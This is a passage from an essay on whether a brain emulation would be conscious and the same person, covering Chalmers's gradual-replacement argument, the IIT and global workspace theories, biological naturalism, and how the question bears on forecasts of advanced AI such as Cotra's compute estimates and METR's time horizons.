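One reason to accept step 1 is Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision but does not know what it is like to see red. Some materialists, such as Daniel Dennett, deny that her physical knowledge leaves anything out. Others, including Block, accept that nobody could work out the experience from the physical facts, but deny that the experience is anything beyond them. They reject step 2 because being able to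 conceive of something does not make it possible, just as people could once conceive of water that was not H2O. According to Chalmers, most materialist philosophers agree with Block.

The zombie argument is about what is possible, perhaps in worlds with different laws of nature, so it bears less on emulation than its name suggests. Chalmers expects a good enough emulation in this world to be conscious. But the reasoning behind step 1 does matter here. If Mary could not work out what red looks like from a complete description of a brain, engineers could not work out whether an emulation is conscious from a complete description of the computer. They would need a further principle linking that description to consciousness, and, as Chalmers says, nobody has a "consciousness meter" to check it with.

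### Replacing a brain one piece at a time

Chalmers's case that the copy would be conscious starts with a gradual replacement.

1. Tiny devices replace Ruth's neurons one at a time. Each device sends its neighbours exactly the signals that the old neuron would have sent.
2. Because the neighbours receive the same signals, Ruth's behaviour never changes. She says throughout that she is conscious.
3. Her consciousness must either vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay.
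4. If it vanished suddenly, one replacement would have switched it off. The engineers could then divide that replacement into ten smaller ones and ask again. In the end, either the change is gradual after all or some minute part makes the difference between a full mental life and none, which is very hard to believe.
5. If it faded, there would be a stage at which Ruth saw the world in black and white, say, while she described a sunset in full colour and believed that nothing had changed. She would be conscious but badly wrong about her own experience. Chalmers finds this implausible too.
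6. So her consciousness probably stays, and the fully artificial system at the end is conscious.

Step 5 is the weakest. A commenter on LessWrong's *How sure are you that brain emulations would be conscious?* pointed out that people with certain kinds of brain damage cannot recognise their condition even when somebody proves it to them. A paralysed patient with this disorder, called anosognosia, may sincerely deny being paralysed. Yudkowsky granted the point, but said he would still expect somebody who had lost consciousness to become much worse at writing philosophy papers about consciousness.

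Anosognosia does not quite match Ruth's case, because patients with anosognosia have lost some brain function and Ruth has lost none. That makes her mistake stranger, but it also means that her failure to notice a change is not evidence that her experience is unchanged. Given Step 1, the process that made her say "nothing has changed" will carry on as before. Somebody who thinks that consciousness depends on living tissue already expects her judgements to stop matching her experience. To rule this out, Chalmers has to assume that a mind in good working order cannot be so wrong about itself. This is plausible, but studies of ordinary brains can't test it, because nobody can remove the tissue from an ordinary brain and keep the function.

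Chalmers also gives little attention to a difference in hardware. If each device sits where a neuron was, the network keeps its physical connections. If the processing moves to a conventional computer, far fewer processors may do the work of all the neurons in turn. Chalmers treats the two cases alike because the model has the same pattern of cause and effect in both. Someone who thinks the physical connections matter could accept his conclusion about the devices but reject it for the computer.

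### What the copy would say

Ruth's emulation would insist that it was conscious. By assumption, it behaves exactly as she would, so it would insist on this even if it were not. The likelihood ratio is then

A working copy of a person would behave as that person does, so it would say "I am conscious" whether or not it was. The probability of the statement is 1 in both cases, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1, so hearing the copy say it should not change our estimate of how likely it is to be conscious.

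Multiplying the old odds by 1 does not change them. Someone who thought the emulation had a 70 percent chance of being conscious before talking to it should still think so after talking to it for a year. Cleverer questions would not help, since the emulation would give Ruth's answers to those as well.

Yudkowsky thought that the reason a copy talks about consciousness could help show whether it has a mind. Engineers who set out only to imitate human conversation might build a system that talked about consciousness for reasons unlike ours. Other engineers might copy synapses faithfully, check small pieces against living tissue, and then find that the whole system talked about its experiences. He argued that it would be an incredible coincidence if this talk had a different cause from ours.

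This rules out accidental mimicry, and it is a good reason to take an emulation's reports more seriously than a chatbot's. But another commenter pointed out that copying the synapses guarantees only that the same signals cause the same reports. It leaves open whether experience causes them, which is what people want to know. If Ruth's experience is the pattern of signals, the copy has it too. If her experience is some electrochemical process in her cells, that process causes her reports, and in the copy a silicon substitute causes them without being an experience. Nothing Ruth or the copy says would distinguish these possibilities.

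Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains, few will seriously doubt that these friends and relatives are conscious. He is probably right about what people would believe, but they would base that belief on their friends' and relatives' unchanged behaviour.

### Two theories and a test

If an emulation's reports cannot settle whether it has a mind, a theory of consciousness that researchers had first tested on people might. But two leading theories conflict on whether a computer could be conscious.

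The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ is how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that Φ depends on a system's physical connections, not on the program it runs. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small systems that all count coins and have the same inputs and outputs, but have different causal structures because they are wired differently. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a system has zero Φ if signals pass through it in only one direction, even if it does everything that a system with feedback does.

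Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, concluded from the theory that digital computers "would experience next to nothing" even while running faithful simulations of the human brain. The theory does not require living tissue, however. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) attributes the near absence of experience to the modular design of present computers, so chips with physical connections like a brain's might be conscious.

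According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when information about it enters a limited-capacity workspace, which makes that information available to many specialised systems in the brain. *Why ChatGPT isn't conscious*, an article in The Federal by several consciousness researchers, treats such a workspace as something a machine could have. An accurate emulation of Ruth's brain would reproduce her workspace, so on this theory it should be conscious.

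*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint test of the two theories. Supporters of both helped design the experiment and agreed in advance what would count as failure. Neutral researchers collected the data. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded brain activity with scanners or, in 34 patients, with electrodes inside the skull.

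IIT's supporters expected areas at the back of the brain to represent an image and stay synchronised for as long as the person saw it. The workspace theory's supporters expected a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the image appeared and another when it vanished.

| | Prediction that did well | Prediction that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | Activity at the back distinguished faces from objects with over 95 percent accuracy for about as long as the image lasted | Areas at the back did not stay synchronised |
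| Global workspace theory | Activity at the front also distinguished faces from objects, with about 70 percent accuracy | None of 655 electrodes at the front showed the predicted bursts at both the start and the end |

Poor measurement is unlikely to explain the failure of the workspace prediction, because the same methods detected strong responses at the front of the brain when images appeared, and responses elsewhere in the brain when they disappeared. IIT's failure is slightly less certain, because the electrode recordings included only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas that mattered most. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that workspace supporters have since published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test both theories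 in monkeys and mice.

We can learn very little about computers from these results. The experiment tested where and when conscious perception happens in the brain, but it did not measure Φ. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that supporters could revise their claims about the brain and keep the mathematical or computational core of their theory. Even clear evidence that conscious perception happens at the back of the brain would not have shown that consciousness depends on Φ, because recurrent processing theory also places it there. On that theory, consciousness requires feedback from later stages of perception to earlier ones, and the researchers who wrote for The Federal think that software could have the relevant kind of feedback.

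### From brains to machines

A theory could pass every test on people and still leave us unsure whether a machine is conscious. Florentin Koch's *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* (2026) explains why. Researchers can estimate, at least roughly, how likely consciousness is in people when some indicator, such as a global workspace, is present, because people can usually report whether they saw something. For machines, nobody has a set of cases already known to be conscious or unconscious. If the indicator accompanied conscious perception in 99 out of 100 human trials, using the same figure for a computer would require assuming that the connection between the indicator and consciousness also holds in computers, which the human trials do not test.

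In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the theoretical neuroscientist Caitlin Lienkaemper similarly says it is unclear whether predictions that hold for human brains would hold for machines.

*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) is more hopeful. It argues that the outcome of the dispute between IIT and functionalism will depend on which better explains human consciousness, not on how sophisticated machines become. Scientists do extend well-tested theories to cases they can't check, and if one theory explained far more about human experience than its rivals, we should trust it in other cases too. But in a brain, physical connections and function tend to change together. A drug that causes unconsciousness by disrupting the interactions between brain areas also disrupts whatever those interactions were doing. An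 emulation would keep the function while changing the physical structure, so the theories would disagree about whether it was conscious, and we would have no independent way to check.

Koch suggests approaching the problem through intermediate systems, such as neurons grown in a dish, brain-like chips and simulations based on wiring maps. Researchers could vary the material, the connections or the timing, and see whether indicators of consciousness that agree in brains still agree. If they didn't, we would have a reason not to rely on them in machines. Continued agreement would be necessary for relying on them but not sufficient, because consciousness might have been lost even if the indicators still agreed. So evidence can bear on the assumption, though it does more to undermine it than to establish it.

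Koch says that functionalism can justify carrying evidence over to a machine if the machine preserves the organisation that matters for consciousness. This is hard to establish for an AI system designed from scratch. It would be much easier for an accurate emulation, and most of the remaining doubt would be about functionalism itself.

### Living tissue

The main alternative to functionalism is biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on biology. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth defends a version in which consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. In *The illusion of conscious AI*, he argues that brains have no clean division between "mindware" and "wetware" like the one computers have between software and hardware, and that even a single neuron is a vastly complex biological factory. He says that if the brain is not a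 computer, there is much less reason to expect consciousness in silicon.

In 2026, Seth, Block and Tononi argued in *Nature* that consciousness is "extraordinarily unlikely" in the digital silicon systems behind today's technology. Science and Culture's *Common Sense from a Prestige Science Journal?* (2026) quotes their article at length and with approval. The three scientists agree more on this conclusion than on the reason for it, since Tononi's theory does not require a conscious system to be alive. AI researchers are less sceptical. *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 of them, in which 70 percent expected conscious AI by 2100.

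In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) ask defenders of biological views whether living tissue can process information in ways that machines cannot. Some might answer no, but say that tissue still matters because of what it is made of. An electrical circuit and a set of water pipes can carry out the same logical operation, and perhaps consciousness depends on the physical differences between such systems. Klatzmann and Doerig argue that no experiment could support this view. If surgeons replaced part of a patient's brain with an equivalent chip, the patient would give the same reports and pass the same tests, whether or not any experience had disappeared.

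Other defenders might say that tissue matters because of something only it can do. Their view is testable, but they have to show both that consciousness depends on this ability and that machines can't have it. For example, experiments have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their branches, but nobody has shown that a machine could not combine signals in the relevant way.

Someone who thinks that only living tissue can do the processing behind human behaviour should expect emulations to fail. If Ruth's emulation worked, that would be strong evidence against this view, but not against the view that tissue matters because of what it is made of.

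Klatzmann and Doerig call the untestable view "scientifically inert". They are right that experiments could not support it, but experiments could not support the functionalist's claim that the patient with the chip is still conscious either, because both claims go beyond the reports. Klatzmann and Doerig also suggest that someone who thinks tissue matters in itself would have to doubt a blind patient who reported seeing simple shapes of light when researchers stimulated his visual cortex with electrodes. This seems unfair, because the electrodes stimulated living cortex, which could have produced the experience in the usual way. A chip that replaced the cortex would be a better example.

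Without a decisive experiment, people have to judge which view is simpler or less arbitrary. Chalmers says we know of no principled difference between biological and nonbiological systems that would let only biological ones be conscious, so by default we should think both can be. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, similarly objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. If a machine could have those properties, Seth's argument would count against conventional computers but not against artificial minds in general. Seth partly agrees, since he thinks conscious AI becomes more plausible as AI becomes more brain-like or life-like.

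Chalmers's default is a reasonable starting point, but it does not justify confidence. Every being we know to be conscious is alive, and we have no good opportunity to find an exception until somebody builds something like Ruth's emulation.

### Two copies of one person

Suppose the emulation is conscious, and the engineers run two of them from the same scan. Both remember Ruth's childhood, and both think they are Ruth. Olson argues in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that they cannot both be Ruth, because two people are not one person, and that nothing could make one of them Ruth and not the other. He adds that a single emulation would not be Ruth either, since the engineers make it in exactly the same way. Some philosophers reply that Ruth survives only if there is just one copy. Olson finds this arbitrary, because starting a second computer would then end her life in the first.

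Goldwater (2021) concludes in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading could preserve a person only if a mind is like a novel, which exists equally in every copy, rather than like a painting, which has one original.

No measurement would identify the real Ruth. The two emulations have the same memories and history, and differ only in which machine they run on. If the biological Ruth is still alive, it is easy to check which of the three has her body, but people disagree about whether that is what matters. Kent allows that science might one day find a relevant fact. Before genetics, someone could reasonably have said that a child's father was whoever took on the role, and DNA testing later gave people another way to decide. But a paternity test works because the candidates have different DNA, and two emulations from the same scan would have no comparable difference.

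## What the claim contributes to forecasts of advanced AI

People who forecast advanced AI use the brain as proof that a physical thing can be intelligent, as a guide to how much computing power a machine might need, or as something to copy. Only forecasts of copying depend on the whole reproduction claim, and even those don't require knowing which of two emulations is Ruth. Many forecasters expect human-level AI long before anybody emulates a person.

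### The brain as proof

The human brain can learn languages, prove theorems and run companies. If it does this by physical means alone, the laws of physics allow a generally intelligent machine, in Chalmers's broad sense of "machine". This argument does not depend on whether an ordinary computer could do the same, or whether anyone could copy a particular brain.

Chalmers gives a similar argument from evolution. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without any foresight, so people, who do have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. A weakness of this argument, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised in a commentary on Chalmers's paper, is that evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who asks how hard it was to evolve must live on one of those planets, so our own existence is little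 evidence about the difficulty. Octopuses are some evidence that intelligence is not so hard to evolve, because theirs evolved separately from ours. Chalmers accepted such evidence in a later reply to his commentators, but he gave the argument from evolution only "a secondary role" behind the emulation argument.

Neither argument gives a date. A forecast for any year t is the product of two probabilities:

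P(AI by year t) = P(AI is possible) × P(AI by year t, if it is possible).

The existence of brains is evidence about the first probability, but somebody who is certain that AI is possible can still give the second any value from 0 to 1. Brains provided the same evidence in 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, as they do today. Chalmers lists several later predictions. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, in 1996 Yudkowsky expected runaway growth in machine intelligence by 2021, and in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. They all thought such machines were possible, but they had to base their dates on something else. Yudkowsky extrapolated trends in computer hardware, and Kurzweil estimated when engineers would be able to emulate a whole brain.

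### The brain as a yardstick

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to do the brain's tasks, given the right software. That is a thousandth of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a model of every neuron's firing. A lower figure is to be expected, because a machine can do a task without reproducing how a brain does it.

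His colleague Ajeya Cotra used figures like this in a draft report the same year to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. Her simplest comparison was with a human childhood and youth. A person of about 30 has lived for roughly 10⁹ seconds, so

10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations.

At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that evolution had used about 10⁴¹ operations, counting those performed by all the nervous systems that lived while ours evolved. The two figures differ by 17 powers of ten. If the largest training runs grew tenfold every two years, closing that gap would take 34 years. Cotra gave most weight to comparisons between these extremes, and her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

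This method assumes that a finite number of ordinary computer operations can do the brain's useful work, and that engineers can find methods that are not vastly less efficient than the brain's. It does not assume that anyone can scan a brain or work out how detailed a copy must be. But if some of the brain's tasks relied on a process that no computer can simulate, there might be no number of operations that could do them, and the method would be useless for those tasks.

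Even a correct brain-based estimate of the computing power needed shows only when people could afford that much. Chalmers thought in 2010 that software was the bigger bottleneck, and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide to when advanced AI would arrive. Cotra's approach partly answers this objection, because training is a way of using computing power to find software. But people still have to design the training, and we can't tell from the brain how long that will take.

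### The brain as something to copy

The table's dates for human brain emulation do not all refer to the same achievement, so they are only roughly comparable. *Everything and More*, a paper by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, reports Sandberg's forecast from 2014. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists in *What are memories made of?*. Schons, who led the 2025 report on the state of the field, gives a view in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

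| Forecaster | Date for a human brain |
|---|---|
| Sandberg | 50 percent chance by 2064 |
| Schons | Late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years |
| Neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (medians) | 10 percent chance by 2075, 50 percent by 2125, 90 percent by 2200 |
| Chalmers | Perhaps two centuries after 2100, on conservative assumptions |

Chalmers calls his figure a "seat-of-the-pants" estimate. He expected scientists to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for the remaining details of neurons and the brain's overall structure, and one more for the body and its surroundings.

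The forecasters also disagree about when earlier milestones will be reached. Schons hopes for a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, while the median neuroscientist expected one around 2065. Schons knows the technology better than most of the respondents, but people who devote themselves to a project tend to be optimistic about it. Only 7 percent of the general group and 12 percent of the memory specialists replied to the survey, and those who did may not be typical.

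Sandberg's date depends on how much detail a copy needs. *Everything and More* argues that emulation looks feasible on his timescale if a map of the connections between neurons is enough, because researchers could then succeed by extending existing methods. Mandelbaum thinks a copy that had to reproduce every molecule would require far too much information to be feasible by 2064. The worm and fly models have not yet resolved the uncertainty about scale separation, so that uncertainty applies to these forecasts too.

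*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, largely accepts Schons's dates but warns that the emulations he forecasts may be less than a working person. Most existing brain models keep connection strengths fixed. A human emulation built that way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form new memories. Schons lists changes in wiring caused by activity among the necessary components, but the post argues that his forecast may not allow enough time for them, partly because nobody can watch individual synapses change throughout an intact brain. If the post is right, an emulation that counted as human-level AI would arrive later than the first widely publicized one.

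Schons expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars, give or take a factor of ten. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts global funding for basic neuroscience at roughly half a billion dollars a year over the past 20 years, or about ten billion in total. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The LessWrong post acknowledges that spending on the scale of AI investment, which it puts at hundreds of billions of dollars, would make emulation arrive sooner, but says nobody is likely to spend that much before human-level AI exists.

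### Which comes first

In the emulation argument, people get AI by emulating a brain. The LessWrong post predicts the opposite order, with human-level AI probably arriving within five to ten years and then helping to build emulations. Even with that help, scientists would need 3 to 12 months to grow neurons and learn how they change, 2 to 4 months to test the method on mice, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human brain. These steps mostly have to happen in sequence, so they would take 7 to 20 months in total if nothing goes badly wrong. The post concludes that emulation might come several years after human-level AI, but probably not just a few months after.

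The first emulations would also compete poorly with AI systems. The post estimates that each would use 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at up to five times human speed. At top speed, an hour's worth of human thinking would cost $4,000 to $16,000. Few employers would pay that for work that a human or another kind of AI could do.

None of this refutes Chalmers, who says that his arguments do not show how AI will first be attained. If researchers build human-level AI by another route in 2035, his conclusion will be true even if nobody has emulated a brain. Emulation provides a fallback if every other approach stalls, because people could still try to copy the one kind of system known to work. This makes it less likely that AI will take many centuries, but barely changes the chance that it will arrive in the next ten years.

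### Whether "absent defeaters" says anything

The emulation argument concludes that there will be AI "before long", "absent defeaters". One philosopher who heard Chalmers speak on the subject in New York complained that these qualifications left almost nothing to disagree with. If anything that prevents AI counts as a defeater, the conclusion is only that AI will arrive unless something stops it. The philosopher also accused Chalmers of shifting the burden of proof by asking his audience for reasons to doubt the premises instead of giving reasons to believe them.

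Chalmers's paper defines "defeater" narrowly enough to avoid the complaint about emptiness. A defeater is something that prevents intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers notes that counting anything that prevents the outcome would have made his conclusion nearly trivial. A nuclear war that ended all research in 2060 would be a defeater, and the argument would survive. But if rich and peaceful societies tried to emulate brains for 300 years and never succeeded because the models always behaved wrongly, no defeater would be involved. They would have lacked the capacity itself, so premise (ii), that we will have the capacity to emulate the brain, would be false.

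Chalmers admits that the line between lacking a capacity and being in unfavourable circumstances is blurry, and that a shortage of resources could fall on either side. If emulating a brain took more energy than the sun produces, a defender could call the shortage of energy a defeater and keep premise (ii). No energy requirement, however absurd, would then count against the argument, which comes close to what the critic feared. A defender who wants to use the argument to forecast the future should count an impossible resource requirement as a lack of capacity.

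The charge about the burden of proof is partly fair. Chalmers gives positive reasons to think that the brain is a machine, and he derives the possibility of emulation from claims about physics. But part of his case for what people will achieve in practice is that "there do not seem to be limits to progress here". That is a reason to expect success eventually, but only a weak reason to expect it by any particular date, so his argument depends on his allowing centuries for it.

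That long period makes defeaters more important. As Prinz (2013) points out, the claim about what will happen absent defeaters is substantive, but how likely AI is depends on how likely the defeaters are. Suppose, for illustration, that each year brings a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster that ends AI research for good. The chance of avoiding one for 25 years is 0.999²⁵, or about 98 percent. For 300 years it is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 percent. Someone forecasting AI by 2300 therefore has to account for a risk that someone forecasting it by 2050 could almost ignore.

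### What forecasters measure now

In 2010 nobody had an AI system whose general abilities were worth measuring against a skilled worker's. Now forecasters can start from the systems themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ).

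Here t is how long a task takes a person, and k determines how steeply a model's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's "50 percent time horizon".

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for its GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon grew 61-fold in those 29 months, doubling about every five months. METR's fitted trend has a doubling time of about 196 days for all models since 2019, but 89 days for those since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026).

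By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons longer than 16 hours.

A forecast of this kind can be a simple extrapolation. If the horizon is 16 hours in March 2026, it needs almost exactly seven doublings to reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. That would happen in the middle of 2028 if each doubling takes four months, or at the end of 2029 if each takes 196 days. The calculation could easily be wrong. The trend might slow down, and a model that completes year-long software tasks half the time might still be bad at most jobs. These doubts are about AI systems and the work people want from them. Nobody has to know how neurons work, or whether a computer can be conscious, to do the calculation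 or to criticise it.

The systems are not copies of brains. Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing. The model would be useless as a copy of the writer, but someone who only wants a machine that writes well does not need a copy.

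Other forecasters rely more on expert judgement than on a trend line. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the results of a Forecasting Research Institute survey, which asked a panel of experts in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, gave a median of 2047. These dates may be too late, since the institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

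Chalmers's own forecast was slower. In 2010 he said that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and that its chance of arriving before 2100 was "somewhere over one-half". It is too early to score either forecast, and he gave no probability for the first. He also wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, but sixteen years later machine learning, one of the routes he left open, has produced systems that complete some two-day tasks about half the time. Human-level AI by 2040 would now surprise far fewer people. The "within centuries" forecast is also easier to defend than it was in 2010, mostly because of progress in machine learning rather than in brain emulation.

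### How much possibility matters to the date

The panel's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a doubt about the reproduction claim should change a forecast. An 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100, with half of that chance falling before 2050, gives

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40,

or about a 40 percent chance by 2050. (This multiplies two medians, and the experts' individual answers might combine somewhat differently.)

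Suppose someone reaches the same 40 percent by giving a 0.95 chance that AGI is possible at all and a 0.42 chance that it arrives by 2050 if it is possible. We can change one number at a time.

| Chance that AGI is possible | Chance by 2050 if possible | Forecast for 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Lowering the chance that AGI is possible to 0.80 quadruples the chance that it is impossible, but the forecast falls by only 6 percentage points. It is hard to go much lower without rejecting the panel's other answer, because anyone who gives AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100 must give it at least an 80 percent chance of being possible. Views about the pace of progress, which determine the second number, vary far more, and halving that number roughly halves the forecast.

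Even this overstates the effect of doubting the reproduction claim, because AGI could be possible if the claim were false. Suppose that somebody gives the claim a 0.8 chance of being true and thinks that, if it is false, there is still a 0.75 chance that engineers could build AGI some other way. The chance that AGI is possible is then

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95.

If this person's confidence in the claim falls to 0.5, the result is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.88, so the forecast for 2050 falls from 40 percent to about 37 percent. An argument that cut someone's confidence this sharply would be a major event in philosophy, but a mildly disappointing new AI model could easily move the forecast by as much.

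The claim matters more to forecasts over longer periods because, given enough time, AGI will almost certainly arrive unless it is impossible or a defeater intervenes. Suppose that AGI, if it is possible, has a 0.98 chance of being built by 2300. Lowering the probability that it is possible from 0.95 to 0.80 then lowers the forecast by 15 points, from 93 percent to 78 percent. The emulation argument is about long-term forecasts like this one.

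These calculations treat the two probabilities as independent, which they may not be. Someone who comes to believe that human thought depends on an uncomputable process should probably lower both. Computers might then do well on many tasks and get stuck on others, so AGI, even if possible, would have to wait for a new kind of device. Such an argument could lower a forecast for 2050 a great deal, but only by giving people a reason to expect AI progress to stall.

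### If the claim were false

Which forecasts would change depends on where the claim failed. If a copy of a brain had to include every molecule, the predicted dates for human brain emulation would move from this century or the next to the very distant future, or possibly to never. Chalmers would lose premise (ii) and would have to support "within centuries" by other means, such as machine learning. The brain would still show that a physical thing can be intelligent. Extrapolations of METR's time horizons would not change, because they don't depend on engineers copying a brain.

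If the brain used a process that computers cannot simulate, brain-based estimates like Cotra's would also be unreliable. The brain would no longer be evidence that a computer can be generally intelligent, though it would still be evidence that some physical device can. Forecasts based on AI performance would change only if some human work required that process and computers had no other way to do the work. We might then expect scores on some kinds of task to stop improving, however much computing power developers used. METR's results show no such limit so far, but most of its tasks involve software, so a limit in other kinds of work could go unnoticed for some time.

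If something nonphysical helped control what people do, the brain would not prove that a physical thing can be intelligent. The best evidence would then come from computers, which already do many things that people once thought required a human mind.

Finally, emulations might behave exactly like people and have no minds. This would not change forecasts of what AI can do, since both METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ask about performance, but it would change forecasts of survival. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them later. On average, they gave a 62 percent chance that brain emulation would ever be technically able to revive people preserved by 2025, and 73 percent at least leaned towards regarding emulation as genuine revival. McKenzie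 and colleagues acknowledge that people in this field are likely to be optimistic about it. If emulations had no minds, the chance of reviving anyone this way would be zero.
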